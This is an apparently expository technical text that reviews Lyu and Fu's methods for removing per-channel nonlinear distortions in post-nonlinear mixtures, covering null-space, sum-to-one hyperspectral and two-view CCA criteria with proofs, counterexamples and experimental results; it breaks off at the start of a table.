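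### The second-derivative argument

This calculation requires that s can change while t stays fixed. Lyu and Fu call factors locally free if each has a continuous range of possible values whatever values the others take. Independent factors are locally free, and so are most correlated ones. For example, height and weight are correlated, but people of the same height differ in weight. Let K̃ be the number of locally free factors.

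Now take one column q of Q and differentiate its relation in two free factors i and j, which may be the same factor. Channel m contains factor j with strength a_mj, so the chain rule gives

q₁ a_1i a_1j h₁″(u₁) + … + q_M a_Mi a_Mj h_M″(u_M) = 0,

where u = As. There are K̃(K̃ + 1)/2 ways to choose the pair, and each gives an equation for every column of Q. At any fixed s, these are linear equations in M unknown numbers, the second derivatives. If zero is their only solution, every h_m is affine over the values that occur.

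The coefficient matrix can be written as a Khatri-Rao product. For two matrices U and V with the same number of columns, column m of the Khatri-Rao product U ⊙ V lists every product of an entry in column m of U with an entry in column m of V. Let B be the matrix whose column m lists the products a_mi a_mj for all pairs of free factors. The coefficient matrix is then Qᵀ ⊙ B, and we need its M columns to be linearly independent. For the scales, the columns of B are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which are linearly independent.

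The lemma that Lyu and Fu use states that the columns of U ⊙ V are independent if

krank(U) + krank(V) ≥ M + 1,

where krank is the Kruskal rank and neither matrix has a zero column. Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues (2016), in *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, give a short proof. Suppose some columns of U ⊙ V are dependent, and take the smallest dependent set, with S columns. Arranging each column as a matrix turns the dependence into U_S E V_Sᵀ = 0, where U_S and V_S contain the S chosen columns and E is diagonal with no zeros on its diagonal. By Sylvester's inequality, the rank of this product is at least rank(U_S) + rank(V_S) − S, so the two ranks sum to at most S. If S were no larger than krank(U), U_S would have rank S and V_S would have rank zero, which is impossible without zero columns. The same holds with U and V exchanged. So S exceeds both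 Kruskal ranks, and it must be at least their sum. If that sum is M + 1 or more, there are too few columns for a dependence.

Bhaskara and colleagues show that the lemma can't be improved in general, using two orthonormal bases placed side by side. In two dimensions, and up to scale, their example is the matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose Kruskal rank is 2. In its Khatri-Rao product with itself, any three columns are independent, as the lemma guarantees, but the four together are dependent because twice the sum of the first two equals the sum of the last two.

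Typical matrices do better than this worst case. If the entries of U and V come from a continuous distribution, Sidiropoulos and colleagues show that the product almost surely has the largest rank that its size allows. Lyu and Fu can't rely on this, because Q is the output of an optimisation and may be atypical. They assume only that Qᵀ has Kruskal rank at least 1, which holds because Q has no zero entries. (One nonzero entry in each row would be enough.) B therefore needs Kruskal rank M, and since it has K̃(K̃ + 1)/2 rows, this requires

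K̃(K̃ + 1)/2 ≥ M.

They then prove that B has this Kruskal rank for almost every A. The determinant of any M rows of B is a polynomial in the entries of A, and a polynomial that is nonzero at one point is nonzero everywhere except on a set of measure zero, so it is enough to find one A that makes these determinants nonzero. Let column k of A contain the powers 1, z_k, z_k² and so on. Each row of B then contains the powers of a product z_i z_j, so any M rows form a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible if the products all differ. For example, z = 2, 3 and 5 give the products 4, 9, 25, 6, 10 and 15, which all differ.

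### How many factors and channels are enough

If all K factors are free, the theorem covers any number of channels from K + 1 to K(K + 1)/2. That means exactly three channels for two factors, four to six for three factors, and 11 to 55 for ten factors.

With only one factor, the range is empty and recovery does fail. Suppose the same parcel is weighed on two scales. The criterion becomes h₁(s) = h₂(s), which holds whenever both channels use the same invertible function, such as the cube or the exponential. The analyst can convert either scale's readings into the other's, but can't tell which readings, if any, are proportional to weight. More scales would not help, because with only one freely varying factor there is no mixed derivative to take.

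The upper limit is less of an obstacle than it looks. Lyu and Fu write that the model is not identifiable if M exceeds K̃(K̃ + 1)/2. This can be true if the analyst uses only one relation. Take two factors with s > t > 0 and four channels that carry s, t, s + t and s − t. Since

2s² + 2t² = (s + t)² + (s − t)²,

squaring every channel satisfies a relation with no zero weights, and squaring is invertible on positive numbers. But four channels and two factors have two independent relations, and the squares satisfy only one of them. The analyst could also leave out a channel and apply the theorem to the other three. More generally, any K + 1 channels meet the condition when there are at least two factors and all are free, so surplus channels do no harm.

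Lyu and Fu's experiment with proportions confirms this. They mixed three factors that sum to one into five channels. Only two of the factors are free, so the condition fails because it would require 3 ≥ 5, yet the learned corrections removed the distortions. They think this probably happened because Qᵀ had its full Kruskal rank of 3, which adds to B's Kruskal rank of 3 to give the required 6. In fact, Qᵀ must have full Kruskal rank here. If three rows of Q were dependent, some combination of the relations would involve only the other two channels. Those two vary independently, so their functions would have to be constant, which is impossible because the functions are invertible.

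The proof also works for proportions, where one factor is not free. If the third share is 1 − s₁ − s₂, raising s₁ lowers it by the same amount, so channel m responds with strength a_m1 − a_m3. These differences replace the entries of A in the equations, and the argument still holds. If the dependence is curved, however, the second derivative also contains terms in h′, so the proof doesn't support Lyu and Fu's broader remark that some factors may depend completely on others. For example, for a given A with four factors and five channels, one can choose curved functions h_m and let s₄ be whatever value makes the relation hold. Three factors are then free and 6 ≥ 5, but the curved functions still satisfy the criterion. Such a match between A and s₄ would be a coincidence, but the proof doesn't exclude it.

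### What "almost surely" excludes

The theorem holds for almost every A, but some of the exceptions are ordinary matrices. Suppose the third scale holds two copies of the first parcel and nothing else, so that A has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). The only linear relation is between the first and third scales, so nothing constrains the second scale's distortion, and no Q without zeros satisfies the criterion. The same happens whenever a channel carries a factor that reaches no other channel. Zeros in A are not always a problem, though, since the matrix for the original three scales had two.

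The theorem also doesn't cover mixtures with as many factors as channels, because they have no linear relations to restore. Lyu and Fu mention that their method therefore can't handle causal discovery, where researchers use post-nonlinear models to infer which of two variables causes the other. In *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, Nguyen and Fu (2025) consider the post-nonlinear model reasonable for applications such as hyperspectral imaging and audio separation, but note that most representation learning problems may lack such structure.

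### The linear mixture that remains

After a successful correction, channel m outputs c_m u_m + d_m. In matrix form, the output is CAs + d, where C is the diagonal matrix of unknown slopes c_m. This is a linear mixture, and separating its factors requires a further assumption, such as independence or simplex structure.

Lyu and Fu call their result subspace identification. The N values of each factor form a vector, and the K vectors span a K-dimensional subspace, which the method finds. Any basis for this subspace gives the factors up to an invertible linear map. The constants d_m need not vanish when the criterion holds exactly, contrary to what Lyu and Fu state. For example, adding 1 to the first scale's output, 1 to the second's and 2 to the third's leaves the relation intact. The factors therefore also have an unknown shift, which the analyst can remove by subtracting each output's average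 if only the factors' variation matters.

The second-derivative argument works whatever the source of the linear relation, including a requirement that the factors sum to one or that two views agree.

### Finite samples

With N observations, Lyu and Fu minimise the average of ‖Qᵀf(x)‖² and use a small neural network with R hidden units for each f_m. Leaving out constants, their second theorem bounds the mean squared second derivative of the h_m by

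(ν + R^(1/4)/N^(1/4)) / σ²,

with high probability. Here ν is the error with which the networks can approximate the ideal corrections, and σ is the smallest singular value of Qᵀ ⊙ B. Wider networks can reduce ν but increase the second term. That term falls slowly with the sample size, since halving it takes 16 times as much data.

The slow rate comes from estimating derivatives. The average loss over the whole distribution, ε, exceeds the training loss by an amount proportional to 1/√N. The proof estimates a second derivative from values at a point and at distance Δ on either side. This divides the errors in those values by Δ² and adds an approximation error proportional to Δ². With the best Δ, the squared error is proportional to √ε, and hence to N^(−1/4).

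Because the bound divides by σ², it can become much worse when σ is small. Bhaskara and colleagues prove a version of the Khatri-Rao lemma for singular values, which implies here that σ is at least the length of the shortest row of Q times the smallest singular value of B, divided by √(M + 1). The guarantee can therefore weaken if a channel barely takes part in any relation, or if two channels have nearly the same blend of factors. For example, if the third scale carries the first parcel and only 1% of the second, the mixed derivative gives 0.01 q₃h₃″ = 0, and any error in this equation becomes 100 times larger when we solve for q₃h₃″.

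The bound also has to be judged relative to the slopes. For moderate u, 0.001eᵘ has a small second derivative only because the whole function is small; relative to its slope, it is as curved as eᵘ. Shrinking every output likewise reduces the training loss without reducing this relative curvature. To keep the corrections invertible, Lyu and Fu train a second set of networks to rebuild x from f(x), which discourages complete collapse but does not determine the scale of the outputs.

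### Experiments

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first uses a singular value decomposition to set the columns of Q to the D directions in which the current outputs are smallest, then trains the networks with Q fixed. It doesn't enforce the rule against zeros in Q, but Lyu and Fu report that none appeared in their experiments.

Their main simulation mixed three independent uniform factors into five channels, so the condition held with 6 ≥ 5. The distortions were variants of the exponential, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. With 10,000 samples and 256 hidden units, plots of all five functions h_m looked straight. Lyu and Fu then varied the width of the networks and measured the distance between the true and estimated subspaces, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The averages over five trials were:

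| Hidden units | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 samples | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 20,000 samples | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Both very narrow and very wide networks did worse, which is consistent with the bound. The evidence on sample size is weaker. Doubling the data improved the distance by at most 0.03, within about one standard deviation across trials at every width. We should expect a small gain, since the sample-size term in the bound falls by only 16% when N doubles. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover these networks, because it assumes that f has four derivatives, while the experiments used rectified linear units, whose output has a sharp corner.

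Lyu and Fu also tested the method on EEG recordings from 130 sensors, made while a person looked at pictures of faces or scrambled faces. They removed the estimated distortions, reduced the result to 30 dimensions and trained two simple classifiers to tell which type of picture the person was seeing. The average error rates were 40% and 39%, compared with 46% and 47% for the raw recordings. The best competing methods reached 43% with each classifier, three to four points higher, with a standard deviation of about three points across five trials. Nobody knows the true distortions in these recordings, so the method may have lowered the error by removing them, or by making the two types of picture easier to separate without recovering the underlying signals.

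Fitting a separate network for every channel takes a lot of computation when there are many channels. Both theorems also assume that the optimisation problem has been solved, but the problem is nonconvex and the algorithm is not guaranteed to solve it, so training may stop at a poor solution.

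## Removing distortions when the latent weights sum to one

The null-space criterion needs more channels than independent factors, so that there are linear relations to restore. Proportions always provide one relation, because they sum to one. For a hyperspectral pixel with K materials, the model is still x = g(As), where s_k is the share of material k, column k of A is that material's spectrum, and each wavelength band is a channel.

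The distortions here come from the sensor, but materials can also interact with one another. *Deep Nonlinear Hyperspectral Unmixing Using Multi-task Learning* (2024) models these interactions by adding a nonlinear term to the linear mixture. In general, corrections that act on one channel at a time can't remove such interactions.

Suppose the shares of water, soil and vegetation are p, q and r, and three channels carry p, q and 2p + r before distortion. Since p + q + r = 1,

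−p + q + (2p + r) = 1

for every pixel. With 50% water, 30% soil and 20% vegetation, the channels carry 0.5, 0.3 and 1.2, and −0.5 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 1. In general, let u = As be the undistorted channels, and choose weights τ_m so that each column of A has a weighted sum of one. Then τ₁u₁ + … + τ_M u_M = s₁ + … + s_K = 1.

Yang and colleagues absorb these weights into the corrections. They look for invertible functions of one variable such that

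f₁(x₁) + … + f_M(x_M) = 1 for every observation x.

The inverse distortions, each multiplied by its weight τ_m, are a solution if no weight is zero. We still need to determine whether there are other solutions. This step uses only the fact that the shares sum to one. Volume minimisation later uses their nonnegativity to separate them.

### The convexity condition of 2019

As before, let h_m = f_m∘g_m be the distortion that remains after correction. Yang and colleagues proved that every h_m is affine under these assumptions:

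- There are at least three factors, and the shares fill the interior of the simplex.
- The distortions are invertible and twice differentiable.
- A has no negative entries, and at least two of its columns are positive throughout. A further "incoherence" condition ensures that a solution exists.
- The functions h_m are all convex or all concave.

The proof relies on the last assumption. The sum of the h_m is constant, so its second derivatives are zero. If all the terms in one of these derivatives have the same sign, each term must be zero.

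The published proof differentiates once in s₁ and once in s₂, and gives channel m the positive coefficient a_m1 a_m2. But the last share has to fall when s₁ rises, so the correct coefficient is (a_m1 − a_mK)(a_m2 − a_mK), which can be negative. The theorem still holds, because differentiating twice in s₁ instead makes the coefficients squares, (a_m1 − a_mK)², so h_m″ is zero in every channel where materials 1 and K differ. The same argument with other pairs of materials gives this result for the remaining channels, and A no longer has to be nonnegative.

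The trouble is that nobody can check whether h_m is convex, since it contains the unknown g_m. By the chain rule,

h_m″ = f_m″(g_m)·(g_m′)² + f_m′(g_m)·g_m″.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an analyst who knows the sign of g_m″ could choose f_m so that both terms have the same sign. But the two terms cancel in a correct solution, so this rule would exclude the right answer whenever g_m is curved. Their algorithm requires only that the f_m be invertible, a case their theorem doesn't cover.

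### Counting equations

Lyu and Fu (2021), in *Identifiability-Guaranteed Simplex-Structured Post-Nonlinear Mixture Learning via Autoencoder*, proved that invertibility is enough for almost every A if the h_m are twice differentiable and

3 ≤ K ≤ M ≤ K(K − 1)/2.

The upper limit comes from counting equations, as in the null-space proof. Replacing the last share by 1 − s₁ − … − s_{K−1} leaves K − 1 free shares, and differentiating the sum in shares i and j gives

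Σ_m (a_mi − a_mK)(a_mj − a_mK) h_m″(u_m) = 0.

There are K(K − 1)/2 such equations, including those that pair a share with itself, for the M unknown second derivatives. If M is at most K(K − 1)/2, zero is the only solution for almost every A, by the same polynomial argument as in the null-space proof. If M is larger, there are always nonzero solutions too.

The lower limit M ≥ K ensures that suitable weights τ_m exist. The slopes of the h_m must satisfy K − 1 linear conditions, so a nonzero solution normally requires K slopes.

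| Materials K | Free shares | Equations | Channels allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 5 to 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 10 to 45 |

For K = 3, the example above gives h₁(p) + h₂(q) + h₃(1 + p − q) = 1. Its three second derivatives are

h₁″ + h₃″ = 0, h₂″ + h₃″ = 0 and −h₃″ = 0,

so all three functions are straight lines. With K = 5, four shares are free. They give four equations from differentiating twice in the same share and six from mixed pairs, enough for ten channels.

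With two materials, only one share is free, and the criterion fails for the same reason as with one parcel on two scales.

After a successful correction, channel m outputs c_m u_m + d_m. Because the shares sum to one, d_m equals d_m(s₁ + … + s_K), so the output is Âs, where the entries of Â are c_m a_mk + d_m. Lyu and Fu describe Â as A with rescaled rows, which is true only if the constants d_m are zero. Nonzero constants don't affect the recovery of the shares, since the columns of Â are still independent if those of A are. But the materials' true spectra remain unknown.

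### Why more channels can hurt

Each extra channel in this nonlinear mixture adds an unknown function but no new equations, whereas in a linear mixture an extra channel can only help. Lyu and Fu proved a converse to their theorem, showing that if the number of channels M exceeds K(K − 1)/2, some invertible solutions of the sum-to-one criterion leave nonlinear distortion in place.

To see this in the example, add a fourth channel that carries r. Now take

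h₁ = 4u₁ + 2u₁², h₂ = 2u₂², h₃ = −u₃², h₄ = 4u₄ − u₄² − 1.

Each function is invertible over the values that occur, and their outputs always sum to one. For the pixel with shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 2.5 + 0.18 − 1.44 − 0.24 = 1. Yet none of the functions is a straight line. For example, if the soil share doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the second output quadruples.

The general construction starts from a correct solution τ_m u_m and adds a small multiple of ι_m(u_m − a_mK)² to each channel. The numbers ι_m solve the second-derivative equations, so the added terms cancel in the sum. If the multiple is small enough, every function keeps a nonzero slope and remains invertible.

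Lyu and Fu remedy this by dividing the channels into segments of K and requiring the corrected outputs to sum to one within each segment. Each segment meets the condition because K is at most K(K − 1)/2 for K ≥ 3. An image with three materials and 198 bands needs 66 segments. Applying the criterion to all 198 bands at once would require at least 21 materials.

If M is not a multiple of K, Lyu and Fu suggest letting the segments overlap, which generally works only if each segment has its own corrections. In the four-channel example, h₁ and h₂ must have opposite slopes in the segment with channels 1, 2 and 3, because −u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 1, but equal slopes in the segment with channels 1, 2 and 4, because u₁ + u₂ + u₄ = 1. No single pair of functions f₁ and f₂ can satisfy both conditions. Fitting the segments separately gives each shared channel two corrected versions, both affine, and either can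 be used.

The null-space method that Lyu and Fu published in 2022 avoids this conflict because it keeps the weights of each relation in the matrix Q, separate from the corrections. It also imposes all M − K + 1 relations at once instead of a single sum, so it could correct five channels carrying three shares, two more channels than the sum-to-one criterion allows. The channel limit therefore comes from the 2021 criterion, not from the data being proportions.

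### The constant solution and the constrained autoencoder

If the corrections did not have to be invertible, every f_m could be the constant 1/M. The outputs would sum to one but contain no information. To rule out this solution, Yang and colleagues used networks with only positive weights, which produce increasing functions.

Using only positive networks is too restrictive. In the three-channel example, the weights are −1, 1 and 1, so if all the distortions are increasing, f₁ must slope in the opposite direction from f₂ and f₃. Positive networks cannot represent this solution, however many hidden units they have.

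Lyu and Fu instead use unrestricted networks. For each channel, a second network q_m rebuilds x_m from f_m(x_m), as in their later null-space method. Together, the networks form an autoencoder whose intermediate outputs must sum to one. Training minimises the average of ‖q(f(x)) − x‖² and increasingly penalises observations for which the sum differs from one.

For M = K and unlimited data, Lyu and Fu prove that the corrections are invertible and the h_m affine if the constraint holds and the rebuilding error is less than the total variance of the channels, so the error need not be fully minimised. The second-derivative argument doesn't need invertibility to show that every h_m is affine. The first derivatives give K − 1 equations for the K slopes, and for almost every A the slopes must be all zero or all nonzero. If they are all zero, each q_m receives a constant and so outputs a constant.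 Its error is then at least the variance of x_m, and the sum of these errors violates the bound.

An analyst can check this condition, but not convexity, on real data. With more than K channels, some slopes could be zero while others are not, so the analyst should compare each channel's error with that channel's own variance. This check still requires M ≤ K(K − 1)/2, and training may fail to find corrections that satisfy the constraint.

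### What the finite-sample bound measures

The 2019 theorem assumes unlimited data. For a finite sample of N observations, Lyu and Fu proved a bound on the mean squared second derivative of the functions h_m. This bound has essentially the same form as the null-space bound and falls at the same slow rate, N^(−1/4).

The bound measures how much curvature remains in the corrected channels, not the error in the estimated shares. Unlike the null-space bound, it applies only to pixels whose shares all lie between γ and 1 − γ, because the proof requires moving each share both up and down. The margin γ shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/16), so halving it takes about 65,000 times as much data. The bound never covers pixels that contain a single material, although these are the most useful for locating the corners of the simplex.

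### Simulations

Yang and colleagues first tested their method with four factors, four channels and 1,000 samples. Each channel carried one factor, and the distortions were the identity, the square root, the fourth root and log(x + 1). The composed functions looked straight. The corrections needed in this test were all increasing, so positive networks could represent them.

Their larger test had ten channels and four factors, more than the six channels the later theorem allows. But all ten channels had the same distortion, and the algorithm learned one correction for all of them. The quadratic counterexamples need curvatures of both signs, so a single shared quadratic can't produce them. In 100 trials for each of five distortions, the method's error in the shares was usually several orders of magnitude lower than that of volume minimisation on the raw data.

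Lyu and Fu made the problem harder by giving each of three channels a different distortion, one of them decreasing, and drawing A from a Gaussian distribution. After applying each correction method, they estimated the shares by volume minimisation. The table below gives averages over ten trials with 10,000 samples. The subspace distance again ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and the last column gives the mean squared error of the shares after scaling each factor's values to length one.

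| Correction method | Subspace distance | Error in shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 | 0.092 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.74 | 0.097 |
| Positive networks (2019) | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Constrained autoencoder (2021) | 0.008 | 0.000041 |

The sign restriction can explain why positive networks did badly in most of the trials. With a Gaussian A, all eight sign patterns for the three weights are equally likely, and only two of them allow every correction to be increasing. Positive networks therefore could not represent the right answer in about three draws out of four. This explanation is simpler than the one Lyu and Fu suspect, which is that positive networks can't approximate complicated functions.

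When the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000, the constrained autoencoder's subspace distance fell from 0.01 to 0.005, and its error in the estimated shares fell by a factor of about 29. The bound on curvature falls by only 29% over the same range. Because the bound is an upper limit on a different quantity, these results are consistent with it but do not show that it is tight.

The channel limit also appeared in practice. With three factors and four channels, the learned functions were visibly curved. When Lyu and Fu used only three of the four channels, the functions were straight for both subsets they show.

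Noise was a greater obstacle. One test with four factors, five channels and 5,000 samples added noise to the distorted channels. The subspace distance was 0.077 with noise at 0.1% of the signal's power, 0.22 at 1% and 0.51 at 10%. At 10%, the estimated shares were no better than those from an ordinary autoencoder.

### Tests on real images

Both papers use an image of Moffett Field in California, which contains water, soil and vegetation. Yang and colleagues applied one shared correction to 200 bands, which produced much less spurious soil in a lake than volume minimisation alone. Lyu and Fu used 198 bands and 2,500 pixels, and averaged the estimated shares over part of the lake, where the water share should be 1 and the soil share 0. Volume minimisation alone gave 0.66 for water and 0.33 for soil. Positive networks improved these to 0.87 and 0.12, and the constrained autoencoder to 0.94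 and 0.03.

This is a large improvement, but the theorem may not explain it. With three materials, the theorem applies to at most three channels, and Lyu and Fu do not report dividing the 198 bands into segments. If they corrected all the bands together, curved solutions also satisfied the criterion, and something else, such as how the networks were trained, must have favoured a good one. The test also covers only pixels of pure water. A method could put those pixels at a corner of the simplex and still get the proportions wrong in mixed pixels, which have no true values to check against.

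Lyu and Fu also applied the method to small photographs of objects and clustered the resulting representations. With five kinds of object, clustering accuracy was 90%, compared with 84% for an ordinary autoencoder and 83% for the raw pixels. The data had 1,024 channels but only 210 training images, and nobody knows what the true factors of such photographs are or whether they sum to one. The higher accuracy shows that the representation was useful for clustering, but it could be useful without recovering any latent factors.

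## Removing distortions by matching two views

Proportions sum to one, which gives a linear relation among the channels. Two views of the same factors also give a linear relation, because some combination of the first view's channels equals some combination of the second's, even if each view also contains strong signals that the other lacks.

### Linear CCA

Suppose an EEG and an MEG record the same brain response s. Muscle activity c₁ disturbs only the EEG, and a magnetic disturbance c₂ affects only the MEG. Two EEG channels carry s + c₁ and s + 2c₁, and two MEG channels carry s + c₂ and s + 2c₂. The factor s is shared, while c₁ and c₂ are private.

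Suppose each private factor has 100 times the variance of s. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of channels with the largest variance, given that the squared weights sum to one. In the EEG this sum is about 1.3s + 2.2c₁, and s accounts for only 0.4% of its variance. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, finds one weighted sum in each view so that the two sums are as correlated as possible. Doubling the first channel and subtracting the second gives s in both views, so the correlation is one.

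No other pair of sums agrees perfectly, apart from rescaling. Any weighted sum of the EEG channels has the form αs + βc₁, and any sum of the MEG channels has the form γs + δc₂. If they are equal in every sample, then

(α − γ)s + βc₁ − δc₂ = 0.

If the three factors are linearly independent across the samples, all three coefficients must be zero, so both sums contain only s. This holds however strong the private factors are.

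In *Reliable Detection of Unknown Cell-Edge Users Via Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Ibrahim and Sidiropoulos (2020) proved this for any number of shared factors. The two views are the signals received at neighbouring mobile-phone base stations. Phones near the border reach both stations weakly. Phones close to one station drown out the border phones there but hardly reach the other station. CCA finds the subspace of the border phones' signals, and a second step separates the phones using the known form of digital signals. In simulations, error rates were an order of magnitude lower than with a detector given perfect information about the nearby phones' channels.

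The exact result assumes that there is no noise and that the private factors of the two views really are different. Karakasis and Saad (2026) explain in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that without noise, CCA returns whatever the two views have in common. If both instruments pick up hum from the power supply, CCA treats the hum as a shared factor.

More views make the conditions easier to meet. With K shared factors and R private factors in each of V views, the condition in *Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) requires at least K + RV/(V − 1) samples. For K = 5 and R = 50, the minimum is 105 samples with two views and 60 with eleven. The paper's numerical experiments suggest that its conditions are generically sufficient.

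### Matching distorted views

Now suppose the second EEG channel reports the cube of its input. Doubling the first channel and subtracting the second no longer removes c₁. With s = 1, the result is 1 when c₁ = 0 but −23 when c₁ = 1. Karakasis and Saad point out that the order of distortion and mixing matters. Distorting s before mixing would leave a linear mixture of the distorted factor, which CCA could still find, but distortion after mixing destroys the common subspace.

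Lyu and Fu (2019), in *Nonlinear Multiview Analysis*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2020, extended CCA to this case. Each view is a post-nonlinear mixture,

x⁽¹⁾ = g⁽¹⁾(A⁽¹⁾(s, c⁽¹⁾)) and x⁽²⁾ = g⁽²⁾(A⁽²⁾(s, c⁽²⁾)),

where s now holds K shared factors and c⁽¹⁾ and c⁽²⁾ hold R₁ and R₂ private ones. The analyst looks for an invertible correction f for every channel and a matrix B for each view such that

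B⁽¹⁾f⁽¹⁾(x⁽¹⁾) = B⁽²⁾f⁽²⁾(x⁽²⁾)

for all observations. The K outputs on each side must be uncorrelated and have unit variance, which rules out matching zero with zero. The inverse distortions, followed by the weights of linear CCA, satisfy this criterion. The theorems concern whether anything else does.

### The proof for two channels per view

Return to the example, with h₁ and h₂ as the distortions that remain in the two EEG channels after correction. Matching the views requires

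b₁h₁(s + c₁) + b₂h₂(s + 2c₁) = a function of s and c₂ only.

Differentiate in c₁. The right side drops out because the MEG doesn't contain c₁, which leaves b₁h₁′ + 2b₂h₂′ = 0. Differentiating this once more, first in c₁ and then in s, gives

b₁h₁″ + 4b₂h₂″ = 0
b₁h₁″ + 2b₂h₂″ = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b₂h₂″ = 0, and therefore b₁h₁″ = 0. Neither weight can be zero. If b₂ were zero, the left side would be b₁h₁(s + c₁), which changes with c₁ while the right side doesn't. So h₁ and h₂ are straight lines, and differentiating in c₂ gives the same result for the MEG.

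For a general 2×2 mixing matrix A, the determinant of the two equations is b₁b₂a₁₂a₂₂ det A. This is nonzero unless A is singular or one of the channels lacks the private factor.

The equations that remove the distortions therefore come from the private factors, which the analyst wants to discard. Without private factors, the two views' outputs could match and still equal s³ or eˢ rather than s. Only one view needs a private factor to prevent this. Once the EEG's output is a straight-line function of s, the MEG's output must be the same function because the two are matched.

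### The general theorem

For more factors, Lyu and Fu prove that every remaining distortion is affine, for almost all mixing matrices, under these conditions:

- Each view has at least as many channels as factors, M ≥ K + R.
- The shared and private factors are "ubiquitously unanchored", meaning that each can take any value in its range whatever values the others have.
- The matrices B have no zero entries.

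The second condition is stricter than the locally free condition of the null-space theorem because it requires that a factor's range not depend on the other factors. One factor may still equal another plus noise that is usually small, as long as the noise can occasionally be large enough to produce every combination of values. The proof, however, needs only locally free factors, since derivatives involve only small changes.

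The proof takes one row b of B and assumes M = K + R. It differentiates in one private factor, say c₁, and then in each of the K + R factors of that view, including c₁ again. The other view drops out every time, and the result is

Aᵀ diag(b₁a₁, …, b_M a_M) h″ = 0,

where a_m is the strength of c₁ in channel m. A is square and almost surely invertible, and the diagonal matrix has no zeros, so h″ = 0. The condition on B is needed because a channel with no weight has no influence on the match, and its distortion could be anything. As with the null-space method, the algorithm doesn't enforce this condition, but no zeros appeared.

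A second theorem lets the shared factors depend on one another completely, for instance s₂ = s₁². Nobody can then vary s₁ while holding s₂ fixed, so the proof differentiates only in pairs of private factors. These give R(R + 1)/2 equations for the M unknown second derivatives, and the theorem requires

R(R + 1)/2 ≥ M

in each view. Together with M ≥ K + R, this limits K to R(R − 1)/2. Three private factors per view allow up to three shared factors, and five allow ten. More interference thus permits more shared factors, provided that there are enough channels to carry them all.

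### Stacking the views

If x stacks the channels of both views and Qᵀ = [B⁽¹⁾, −B⁽²⁾], the matching criterion has the same form as the null-space criterion Qᵀf(x) = 0. A single view with exactly K + R channels has no linear relation among its channels, so the null-space method can't correct it. Stacking two such views gives 2K + R₁ + R₂ channels but only K + R₁ + R₂ factors, which leaves K linear relations.

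However, the null-space theorem that Lyu and Fu published in 2022 doesn't carry over directly. It holds for almost every mixing matrix, and the stacked matrix is one of the exceptions. The EEG channels contain none of the MEG's private factors and vice versa, so the matrix has two blocks of zeros:

| Channels | s | c⁽¹⁾ | c⁽²⁾ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| View 1 | mixed | mixed | 0 |
| View 2 | mixed | 0 | mixed |

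No channel contains private factors from both views, so differentiating with respect to one private factor from each view gives only 0 = 0. This removes R₁R₂ of the equations that the generic theorem counts.

The loss can matter. Add a third EEG channel that carries s − c₁, and a third MEG channel that carries s − c₂. The stack now has six channels and three factors, and the generic count is 3 × 4/2 = 6 equations, just enough. But the pair c₁, c₂ gives none, so five equations remain for six unknowns. If all the factors lie between −1 and 1, the EEG channels could keep the distortions

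The function is 20u + 3u² in the channel u = s + c₁, 20u − u² in the channel u = s + 2c₁, and 60u + u² in the channel u = s − c₁.

All three functions are invertible over the values that occur, and their sum is 100s + 3s², which doesn't contain c₁. A similar construction gives the same output for the MEG. After centring and rescaling, the views agree perfectly and satisfy every constraint, yet every channel is still curved.

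This example meets the conditions of Lyu and Fu's general theorem as stated, since M = 3 is more than K + R = 2. Their proof covers M = K + R and handles larger views by dividing the channels into groups of that size. This works if the analyst matches the groups separately, but not if the analyst matches all the channels at once. Alternatively, the analyst could add the relation within each view. Three channels with two factors already meet the null-space conditions, so the analyst could correct each view on its own before matching them.

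### What remains after the match

With affine distortions, the problem is linear CCA again, and its uniqueness result applies. The output of each view is

B f(x) = Θs,

where Θ is an unknown invertible K × K matrix. The private factors are gone, but the shared ones are still mixed. Matching can't separate them, because rotating the outputs of both views in the same way leaves the match and the unit variances intact. If K = 1, only the scale and sign of s are unknown. If K = 2, an output might be s₁ + s₂.

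The outputs must also have mean zero. Otherwise both views could shrink their signals almost to nothing and match a constant, which would still satisfy the requirement on their average squares. When the shared factors are three proportions that sum to one, this constraint limits CCA to two outputs, because the proportions have only two linearly independent variations around their means.

Linear CCA without noise needs only about K + R₁ + R₂ samples, but the nonlinear theorems assume that the views match at every possible value of the factors. Lyu and Fu leave a finite-sample bound to future work. Karakasis and Saad explain why agreement on a finite sample proves little. A flexible enough network can map each training observation to any output, so networks for two views can agree on outputs unrelated to the shared factors. Requiring that the data can be reconstructed from the outputs prevents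 different observations from sharing an output, but the outputs can still be otherwise arbitrary.

### Simulations

As in their other methods, Lyu and Fu fit a small network to each channel and use a second network to rebuild x from f(x). Training also penalises differences between each view's output and a common set of values u with mean zero and unit variance. The algorithm alternates between training the networks and computing the best u by singular value decomposition.

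A related method, the deep canonically correlated autoencoder (DCCAE), rebuilds each view from its final output B f(x). Under this model, that is a mistake because the output should contain no private factors, but rebuilding a view requires them.

In the main simulation, the two shared factors lay on a parabola, s₂ = s₁², and each view had three private factors and five distorted channels. This setup meets the second theorem's condition, since 6 ≥ 5. The table gives the average subspace distance, where 0 is perfect, over ten trials with 1,000 samples. Kernel CCA replaces the linear sums of CCA with functions from a fixed family, and deep CCA replaces them with neural networks.

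| Method | Private factors 10 times stronger | Private factors 100 times stronger |
| --- | --- | --- |
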